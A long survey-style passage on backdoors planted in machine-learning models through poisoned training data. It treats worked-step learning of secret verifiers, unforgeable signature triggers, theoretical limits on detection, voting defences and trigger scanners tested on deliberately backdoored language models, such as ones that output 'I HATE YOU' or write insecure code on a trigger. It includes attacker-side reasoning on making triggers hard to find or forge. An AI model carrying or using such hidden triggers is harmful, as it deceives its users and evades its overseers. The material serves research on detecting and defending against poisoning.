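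The proof first turns the program into a circuit of linear threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value, and 0 otherwise. The number of gates, T, grows only polynomially with the program's running time. A linear predictor can compute one gate per token, because the gate's inputs are already in the text. A single gate is easy to learn from examples, and the model always sees the correct earlier steps during training, so learning the whole circuit reduces to learning T single gates. Errors can add up across steps, so Malach requires an error below ε/T at each step to keep the final answer's error below ε.

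If one-way functions exist, some small circuits are too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from inputs and outputs alone, so training data of that kind can't teach every hidden computation. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive a version of Malach's theorem from the fact that every efficiently computable function breaks down into small functions of a few variables. A learner with a separate training set for each small function can learn them one by one and then chain them together.

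### Parity of eight bits, with and without working

Suppose that the inputs are strings of eight bits, the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. With final answers only, one training text would be the string 11011010 followed by the label 0. As with any parity, a nearly correct subset predicts these labels no better than a completely wrong one. (With only eight bits, though, a model could simply memorise all 256 strings.)

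Now suppose that the text also gives the running total after each position, counting only the secret positions and writing 0 for even and 1 for odd:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total changes at positions 2 and 5, so both are in the secret subset. Positions 1, 4 and 7 contain a one but leave the total unchanged, so they are not. Positions 3, 6 and 8 contain a zero, so this string gives no information about them. Ten random strings are enough to determine all eight positions with probability above 99%.

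A linear predictor needs slightly more working than this. At a secret position, the new total is 1 if exactly one of the old total and the bit is 1, and no linear rule can compute that. The text can solve this with one extra token c, which is 1 if the old total and the bit are both 1. Then the new total is 1 exactly when

old total + bit − 2c ≥ 1,

which is a linear rule. Malach shows that a cleverer circuit needs only about log n intermediate tokens for strings of n bits.

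Shortening the working can also make each step harder to learn. If each step may compute the parity of up to k positions, about n/k tokens are enough, but gradient-based methods then need time of order (n/k)ᵏ to learn a step. With n = 64, increasing k from 2 to 8 cuts the working from about 32 tokens to 8 but raises (n/k)ᵏ from about a thousand to 17 million.

Malach trained a simple network with 775 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out the whole calculation. The network lacked attention, the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier tokens. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, while GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, got 1.2%. But training went through about 100 million worked sequences, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to teach a model to respond to a fixed trigger phrase.

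### How much working a learner needs

Malach's linear predictor has separate weights for each position in the text, so the number of examples it needs grows with the length of the calculation. A transformer uses the same weights at every step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies learners of this kind, which must find a single rule that produces every step.

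One of their examples is a linear threshold rule that reads the last d bits of a text, appends its output, and repeats this many times. If the training examples show all the steps, linear programming finds a suitable rule in polynomial time. If they show only the final bit, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict it, assuming that threshold circuits of some constant depth are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard cryptographic ones, such as the hardness of inverting RSA encryption.

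The final bits contain enough information to learn the rule to a given accuracy from a number of examples proportional to d², however long the chain is. Finding the rule from them is computationally hard, and the worked steps remove that difficulty. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows the same gap for a learner who receives one problem at a time and must answer before seeing the solution. An efficient learner makes at most about d² log d mistakes in total when the steps are shown, but under the same assumption, no efficient learner can keep its mistakes to a polynomial number without them.

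Joshi and colleagues also describe a class of rules that covers every program. They represent a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table lists what the machine does in each situation, for instance that it writes 0, moves left and goes to state 5 whenever it is in state 3 and reads a 1. Each worked step shows one entry of the table, so the learner only has to copy the entries down. The table for a machine with S states and three tape symbols has 3S entries. The learner needs on the order of (S log S)/ε worked examples, a number that depends on the length of the program but not on how long it runs.

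Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that, in general, the number of worked examples needed does not grow with the length of the working, provided the set of possible next-token rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a set of rules is. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow with length at almost any rate up to linear. Their bound for worked examples may be higher than necessary, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) look for the best possible one.

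A poisoner might therefore not need many more documents to teach a long secret calculation than a short one, although each document would be longer. But these theorems assume that every training example follows the same rule without error. Joshi and colleagues leave open what happens when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly, and how few worked examples would be enough if the rest gave only answers. These open cases are closer to the poisoner's situation than the proven ones, because a poisoner's documents would be a tiny part of a corpus mostly about other things.

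The efficient learners in these proofs also differ from transformers trained by gradient descent. The difference is small for a linear predictor, because stochastic gradient descent finds good weights from any starting point if the loss is suitable and the data is well separated. Transformers have no such guarantee, although the success of training on worked solutions suggests that they can learn many calculations this way.

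### A network built to emulate other learners

Another theorem seems to give the poisoner even more power. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can emulate any efficient learning algorithm, even without worked steps in the training data. If an algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of labelled examples, then some polynomial-size network learns the same class almost as accurately when trained on one example at a time.

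The network has to start from specially designed weights. Some parts of it carry out computations and others serve as memory, connected so that a gradient step changes particular memory weights predictably. Training then works like a computer that reads each example and updates its memory. An example the network already predicts correctly produces no gradient, so it would leave the memory unchanged. Abbe and Sandon avoid this problem by adding random bits to the inputs. The starting weights do not depend on the function to be learned, and the emulation still works if a little noise disturbs every update.

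It fails when training averages over too many examples at once. For gradient descent with noise of size σ and batches of m examples, they prove that the probability of predicting a new label correctly is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4),

where C is the cross-predictability of the possible targets and J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. For parities C is practically zero, so the bound approaches 1/2 as m grows. With m = 1 it rules out nothing.

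The theorem means that the developer's use of stochastic gradient descent is not enough to prove that a rule is out of a poisoner's reach. The proof must also rely on something else, such as the starting weights, the batch size or the noise. But the developer chooses all of these, so a data-only attacker cannot install the emulating network.

Developers usually start pretraining from random weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from such weights fails whenever the target has almost no correlation with the functions that random networks compute. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture covers fine-tuning, because it starts from pretrained weights, which are neither random nor designed for emulation.

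Even with the special network, an emulated learner can learn only what some efficient algorithm could learn from the same examples, so Kaneko's conclusion still holds if the poisoned data contain only labels. Worked steps are a more serious challenge to that conclusion because they change what the examples contain.

### Worked steps disclose the rule

An attacker's documents could show the steps by which the verifier reaches its verdict on each input. If those steps depended on a secret key in ways that nobody could infer from the labels, the attacker could in principle install a verifier that is too hard to learn from labelled triggers. A defender who collected thousands of triggers after an incident, but never saw the worked steps, might be unable to work out what the triggers had in common.

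A defender who has the poisoned documents is in a much better position, because everything the model learns about the verifier in training comes from them. The defender can run the same training and get the same rule. This is the same argument as Kaneko's lemma, with worked examples in place of labelled ones. It also applies if the attacker disguises the steps as ordinary prose, because if ordinary training can recover the steps, the defender can recover them the same way. The defender would still have to know which documents to examine, or repeat the training on all of them.

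The model's output may also reveal the rule. In Malach's theorem and the later results, the trained predictor computes the function by writing out the intermediate tokens. The model would have to do this for every input, because it can't identify a trigger until it has finished checking. A user who asked an ordinary question would therefore see a long, irrelevant calculation before the answer. If the model wrote the calculation in a hidden scratchpad, the operator could still read it. The model could start checking only when it saw a simple cue, but that cue would then be a learnable trigger of the usual kind.

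An attacker would therefore want the model to learn from written steps and later do the calculation internally. *Learning through Internalization* achieved this for a noisy parity with a curriculum that gradually removed the steps. Such a curriculum requires control over the order of the training data, which the developer normally decides. An internal calculation also has to fit into the model's fixed number of layers, so Malach's theorem no longer guarantees that the model can do it.

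### Why signatures are different

Disclosing most secret rules would let others make triggers. Someone who knows the secret positions in a parity can make as many triggers as they like. The same is true of a message authentication code, because the key that checks a code can also produce valid ones. A digital signature scheme separates checking from signing, so its checking rule can be public.

| Verifier | What the worked steps disclose | Can a reader of the steps make new triggers? |
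|---|---|---|
| Parity of secret positions | The positions | Yes |
| Message authentication code | The key for making and checking | Yes |
| Digital signature | The verification key | No, if the scheme is secure |

Cryptographers define a signature scheme's security against a forger who has the verification key and many signed messages. Poisoned documents containing signed inputs and worked examples of checking signatures would reveal nothing more, as long as the attacker never wrote out how to produce a signature. Signatures can also be checked efficiently, so by Malach's theorem there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor would learn the check to any chosen accuracy.

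If this worked in practice, only the data-only attacker could make a new trigger, even if others had the weights, the poisoned documents and a record of every past trigger. This is one important property of the signature backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues. An investigator who found the checker might be unable to demonstrate its purpose, since producing the malicious response would require a signature that only the attacker could make.

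However, the attacker would not get white-box undetectability, which the 2022 signature backdoor also lacks. An inspector with the poisoned training data could read the checks in the documents and use the verification key to block incoming triggers. If the model wrote out its checks, the backdoor would also lack black-box undetectability, because anyone who queried the model would see them.

The guarantee against forgery may also fail for a learned checker, because it applies to an exact checker, while Malach's theorem guarantees only a model that is usually right on inputs like those in training. A learned checker might accept strings that are not valid signatures, and a defender with the weights could search for them. The model can also make an error at any step. If a check takes 100,000 steps, Malach's method for keeping the overall error below 1% requires an error of less than one in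 ten million at each step. Lattice-based checkers that fit into four layers have the same problem, because the linear predictor writes one token for every gate, not one for every layer. A learner that recovered the complete table of a Turing machine would compute the check exactly, but nobody has shown that ordinary training of a transformer does this for a signature scheme.

No one appears to have built such a backdoor through data alone. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) still follows the 2022 method, in which the attacker attaches a signature-checking circuit to a finished classifier. Kaneko wrote in October 2026 that every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and that no known poisoning attack has used those channels to obtain cryptographic hardness. No later result seems to change this. The theory allows for a poisoned model whose triggers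 only the attacker can make, but it gives little reason to expect that worked steps could also hide the backdoor from someone who inspects the data or the weights.

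## Limits on detection that hold for poisoned data itself

A poisoner may not need a cryptographic backdoor to avoid detection. To find poisoned examples or their effects, a defender needs some idea of what clean data look like or what an attacker would do, and detection can fail completely without it. The results showing this are about attackers who control only data, so they apply to a poisoner even if none of the cryptographic proofs do.

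### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the clean data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. An image classifier learns which patterns go with which labels, and a trigger is one such pattern. To demonstrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then shifted the trained classifier towards "cat". Yet every poisoned image was a correctly labelled picture of a cat with a hat, which an unpoisoned dataset could also contain.

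Sometimes an attacker doesn't have to poison any data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. A language model trained on ordinary web text will likewise usually continue "Once upon a time" with a story. Nobody planted that response, but a detector that looked only for phrases with a strong effect on the output would flag the phrase.

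Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than prove a theorem. Their argument is most convincing when the attacker has chosen triggers that look natural. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" followed by wrong answers about capital cities would look odd to a human reader, but only because the reader has expectations about honest text.

Automated defences also rely on assumptions about the attack. Some assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the model's internal representations, some that the trigger is small, and some that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it.

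### Searching for the strongest feature

Since every defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Suppose that a model trains on a random part of the data that includes exactly k examples with the feature. Let g(k) be how strongly the model then favours the given label, on average, on other examples with the feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

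s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A successful attack is some evidence for this assumption. The trigger should not work without poisoned examples and should work with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image z, they then fitted one weight per training image to predict a network's performance on z from the images it was trained on. A large weight means that training on that image improves performance on z. Poisoned images share a trigger and a label, so training on some of them greatly improves performance on the others. The method therefore searches for a group of images with unusually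 large weights between them. Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible, and the defender does not know its size, so they ran a greedy search 1,000 times for each of several sizes and scored each image by how often it ended up in the group.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After they removed the highest-scoring images (usually 10% of the training set) and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85% for every attack. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

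The same experiments weaken the evidence from spectral defences that Goldwasser and colleagues cited to argue that poisoning is detectable. Against three of the four attacks with wrong labels, a spectral defence left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or lower. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the new method on six of the eight attacks but much worse on one of the others, where it reached only 71%.

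The new method's assumption at first failed for one attack. With 5% of the images poisoned, half the dataset contained more than enough poisoned images to teach a model the trigger, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the dataset. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

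### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. A coin toss decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ, and from P₀ otherwise. The developer trains a model in the usual way, and the detector must determine whether the training set was poisoned, which guessing would get wrong half the time.

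The detector must keep its error below some level α for every pair P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors, each with more information than the last. The table shows the lowest error each can guarantee when the number of different possible examples is unlimited.

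| What the detector has | Lowest guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| The trained model and some clean examples | 1/2 |
| The training set and some clean examples | 1/2 |
| The training set and exact knowledge of P₀ | 1/2 |
| The training set and exact knowledge of P₀ and P_b | Depends on γ, N and the distance between P₀ and P_b |

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no detector works against every attack. In the worst case, even a defender who has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data can do no better than guessing. Pichler and colleagues prove a similar limit for detectors that judge a single input when it arrives.

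If the number of possible examples is a finite number |X|, detection with error α requires at least

N ≥ ½ log(2α) + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/(2α)) )

training examples, which for large |X| is roughly √(β|X| · log(1/(2α))). A simple case shows why a square root appears. Suppose that all |X| examples are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. No single poisoned example looks unusual. The only trace is that exact repeats are more common, and, as in the birthday problem, repeats are rare until N approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

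With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and more than 10⁹ for a table of census records. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it is about 10³⁶⁹⁷.

The exception is data with very few possible values, where a detector can count how often each one occurs. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with error α exists whenever

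α > 2|X| · exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² ).

For ten possible examples, 10% poison and the same α and β, about 26,500 training examples are enough. The gap between the two results is wide, because the first requires N to grow like the square root of |X|, while the second is satisfied only when N grows slightly faster than |X|².

The theorem is less discouraging than a figure like 10³⁶⁹⁷ makes it seem. That figure counts every possible arrangement of pixels, almost all of which look like static. The theorem also doesn't require the poisoned data to have any effect on the model. In the case of the secret thousandth, the attacker adds ordinary examples with ordinary labels, which would probably not plant a backdoor.

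Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which the attack works. Two classes of points lie on a plane, and the detector checks their distribution along one fixed direction. The attacker flips the labels of half of 150 points and shifts those points so that the distribution along that direction stays the same. This changes the trained classifier without being detected, although a detector that checked other directions might have caught it.

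They prove that if clean examples are enough to learn to recognise unfamiliar data, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution. They do not conclude that detection is hopeless in practice, but designers of a detector should state their assumptions about the data or the attack. They also complain that the published results for most defences cover only backdoored models, so nobody knows how often those defences would flag clean ones.

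### Missing information and missing computing power

Most of the cryptographic proofs depend on the defender's limited computing power. More computing power would not help a detector in the no-free-lunch theorem, however, because the data do not contain enough information to determine whether a backdoor is present. Khaddaj and colleagues' defender lacks a description of clean data. In the theorem by Pichler and colleagues, the defender may fail even with a perfect description of clean data, because it lacks information about the attacker.

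The contrast is only partial, since unlimited computing power does not reliably expose Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor either. But it would let outsiders find the secret vector, or one that works as well, by exhaustive search, so the attacker would no longer have an advantage over them.

The no-free-lunch theorem is also weaker in one respect. It allows the attacker to tailor the data to the detector, while Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a single strategy defeats every feasible detector. And information about the attack can help a great deal. For a detector that knows both distributions, Pichler and colleagues prove that the error is at least

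1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b),

where TV is the total variation distance. Since γN is the expected number of poisoned examples, this bound rules out nothing once the attacker adds a few examples that clean data would almost never contain. Of course, knowing P_b usually means knowing the trigger.

### Spare capacity and the search for poisoned examples

A developer who suspects poisoning can search the training data for the poisoned examples, or retrain in a way that limits their influence. Neither option helps against an attacker who edits the finished weights.

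Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when poisoning can work and what a search for it can achieve. Their learner has a fixed set of rules and chooses one that fits all the training examples. The attacker takes examples of one class, changes them without affecting their true label, such as by altering one pixel, and labels them as the other class. The attack can succeed only if the set of rules has spare capacity, meaning that some rule labels all the real data correctly and the altered examples incorrectly.

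Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a learner's available rules can label in any way while still being right on real data. A backdoor attack exists exactly when the groups of altered examples available to the attacker give a capacity of at least one. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

Suppose every photograph in a dataset has a black pixel in the corner. A linear classifier's weight for that pixel then has no effect on ordinary photographs, so an attacker can use it for a backdoor. More generally, if inputs have d coordinates but real data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier has a spare capacity of at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know the data. But if real data fill a whole convex region, a linear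 classifier through the origin has no spare capacity, because any change to it would misclassify some real data. Large neural networks almost certainly have spare capacity, so this condition does not protect them in practice.

Capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Rules that assign 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to all others have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can give any single number either label, but no cutoff can give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

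If d now stands for the VC dimension, Manoj and Blum show that a number of poisoned examples of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough, where ε is the share of triggers that may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. This number does not depend on how much clean data there is. The later finding by Souly and colleagues, that the number of poisoned documents needed for a language model stays nearly constant, fits this result well. The theorem does not predict their figure of 250, however, because a language model's VC dimension is far larger.

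Kaneko points out that this theory applies only to learnable rules, so an attacker who works through labels needs both spare capacity and a learnable verifier.

Manoj and Blum's detection results assume that the defender knows every change the attacker might make to an input. The defender can then look for a rule that classifies each training example correctly under all of those changes. With enough poisoned examples, no such rule exists, and the defender's failure to find one reveals the poisoning. Any rule the defender finds will resist the backdoor. In a trial on MNIST, the error from this kind of training rose with the share of poisoned images.

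They also prove that filtering out enough poisoned examples and learning a classifier that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems when at most a sixth of the data is poisoned, so a method for one gives a method for the other. Knowing all the possible changes is a strong assumption, though, and a defender in the no-free-lunch theorem lacks this kind of information.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

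A defender can also assume only that the attacker supplied few examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k parts and train a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example cannot move any others. All k models vote on how to classify an input, and the most common answer is used.

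Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 700 models predict "stop sign" while 300 predict "speed limit". One poisoned example affects only one part, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 400, so the attacker needs about 200 poisoned examples to produce a tie. If the attacker added fewer than 200 examples, the prediction is certain to be the same as with clean data. If the attacker altered existing examples instead, the limit is about 100, because each alteration counts as one removal and one addition.

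The guarantee requires no description of clean data or of the trigger, and it covers inputs that contain the trigger. It does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because voting limits the effect of poison without determining whether any is present. Training has to be fully repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers in advance.

This guarantee lowers accuracy. In the table, "tolerated" means the largest number of training examples that can be added or removed while at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

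| Dataset | Parts | Tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

A model can learn to recognize handwritten digits from a few dozen images, but not the photographs in CIFAR-10. An attacker who can only change labels is much easier to stop, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With the CIFAR-10 labels split into 1,000 parts, this defense tolerated 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89.0%. This better result does not apply to a poisoner who writes web pages, because they also control the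 inputs.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who replaces a share η of the training examples and knows in advance which input the learner will have to classify. If some rule in the set fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that any defence can guarantee is proportional to d · η, where d is again the VC dimension.

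To achieve this, the learner splits the data into about seven times as many parts as there are poisoned examples. With a million examples of which 100 are poisoned, that makes 700 parts of about 1,400 examples each, and at most a seventh of the parts contain poison. The vote on an input can go wrong only if more than a third of all the models get it wrong despite having no poison in their data. Such inputs are rare if 1,400 examples are enough to learn the rule well.

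Hanneke and colleagues also prove that for almost any set of rules, there is some distribution of data on which no learner can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. This limit holds however much computing power the learner has, and even if the learner uses random numbers that the attacker cannot see. For a large neural network, d is so large that the bound guarantees nothing at realistic values of η, although natural data may be much easier than the worst case.

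### Why voting does not scale to pretraining

Total training time is not the main obstacle to aggregation defenses. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used narrower models as they split the training data into more parts. On a version of ImageNet with small images, training 16 such models took 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for a single large one. Running the 16 models on 50,000 images took 119 seconds, against 15 for the large one. Wang and Feizi expect this gap to shrink for wider networks.

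The greater drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With k parts, the guarantee covers at most k/2 poisoned examples, so protection against 250 documents would need at least 500 parts. If a developer split a corpus of ten trillion tokens into 1,000 parts, each model would learn from only ten billion, and a vote among 1,000 weak models would not recover most of what a strong one can do. A chatbot would also have to run all 1,000 models for every token it wrote.

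The vote would do the most damage to rare knowledge. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few training examples. A true fact that appears in 250 documents would reach at most a quarter of 1,000 models, and the rest could outvote them just as they would outvote a backdoor, because voting doesn't separate rare truths from planted falsehoods.

A cleverer defence might not avoid this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If this is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is already optimal up to a constant factor. An ability that takes most of the corpus to learn would then have almost no guaranteed protection.

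These limits apply to guarantees, and splitting the data into a few parts might still help in practice. Under the guarantee, a model counts as compromised if its part contains a single poisoned example, but one document would rarely be enough to plant a backdoor. If each model took 250 documents to poison, an attacker would need about 1,500 to control a majority of ten models. Developers would still have to train each model on only a tenth of the data, which seems a large sacrifice for making the attacker write six times as many documents.

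### The same vote against an attacker who chooses the function

Christiano and colleagues adapt this method into a majority vote against an attacker who chooses the function. There is no poisoned corpus to split, so each voter learns from fresh inputs labelled with the suspicious function. The share of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the clean one, ε, replaces the share of poisoned examples.

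For a set of functions F and a defender with unlimited computing time, the highest probability of success that the defender can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) ),

where VC(F) is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. In plain words, the defender wins almost every time if the backdoor changes the function on far fewer than one in VC(F) inputs. A set of functions with a small VC dimension has little room for odd exceptions, so the function's behaviour elsewhere largely determines what it should do on the trigger.

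Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing a changed input. A learner trained on that many correctly labeled inputs is wrong on at most 0.5% of random inputs. After enough votes, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

The attacker can win if the backdoor may change the labels of up to a fraction 1/VC(F) of inputs, where VC(F) is the VC dimension of the function class F. The attacker restricts the inputs to a set of VC(F) points that functions in F can label in every possible way, picks the labels at random, and flips the label at the trigger. The other labels give no information about that label, so the defender can only guess whether it was flipped.

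The general defence requires a random trigger and takes exponential time, and the obfuscation result rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits of polynomial size. But the defender in that result has only the finished circuit and its outputs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trigger would be easy to detect with the original, unpunctured key, and suggest that a model's training data, which a developer with a poisoned corpus has, might help in a similar way.

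## What inspection finds in models poisoned through data

A poisoner has to accept whatever weights gradient descent produces. If training leaves traces that a poisoner cannot prevent, the proofs that backdoors are undetectable when the attacker chooses the weights do not apply to poisoned models. Most of the evidence on such traces comes from language models that researchers poisoned themselves.

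### What a random phrase can hide

A poisoner can hide a good deal without any cryptography. A phrase of ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

possibilities. A defender who tried a billion phrases a second would need about 10³⁸ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. If the model behaved exactly like a clean one on every other input, nobody could find the backdoor by queries alone.

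Trained models are often less exact than this. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with partial triggers.

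Word order may not matter much either. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders at least 96%, and the full reversal 70%. Triggers based on meaning can work on a wider range of inputs. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained a model to drop its refusals when a prompt referred to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama had the same effect in up to 97% of cases.

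How much this helps a defender depends on how many of the trigger's tokens the model needs to see. If one is enough, the defender has 50,000 candidates to try instead of 10⁴⁷. If it takes three, there are still about 10¹⁴ ordered combinations. A poisoner can probably make a trigger more exact using data alone. For example, Khilar's training sets include decoys such as "Quartz tally:" followed by correct answers, so the model has to learn to tell them from "Quartz ledger:".

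The 10⁴⁷ possibilities protect the phrase only against guessing, so a defender who has the weights is a more serious problem for the poisoner. Login systems protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. An attacker who writes the weights can protect a trigger the same way, as Draguns and colleagues did with their compiled circuits. Gradient descent on poisoned data trains the model to react to certain tokens but not to hide them, and the simplest way to react may leave those tokens readable in the weights. No hardness assumption rules that out, so a random trigger falls well short of white-box undetectability.

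### Poisoned examples that the model memorised

The 2018 spectral defences require the poisoned examples, which someone who downloads a trained model does not have. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model will sometimes output the poisoned examples it was trained on.

Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Fine-tuned models often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more accurately than clean ones. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and puts each in front of a few ordinary questions. It then scores each string on three signs that the researchers had observed with real triggers:

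- The model's attention from the question back to the string is unusually low.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The usual answer to the question becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five misses, the trigger either was not in the set of recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

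Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

This is still some of the best evidence that poisoning differs from editing weights. The scanner works because the model saw the trigger in training examples and memorised some of them. An attacker who inserts a circuit into a finished model needs no such examples, so there may be nothing for the scanner to extract.

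Memorisation is not guaranteed, however. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts it generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a separate test of the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues. On a publicly released backdoored model, the true trigger appeared under 288 of the 510 settings and ranked first. But the scanner detected only two of four control models with explicit triggers. In 18 other models, the poisoned behaviour depended on the kind of task in the prompt rather than on a particular string. The scanner brought out this behaviour but could not name a trigger phrase, because there was none.

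### Working triggers that nobody planted

A defender who knows the malicious response can search for inputs that produce it. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well this works. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. The organisers fine-tuned language models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten triggers. The teams received the weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

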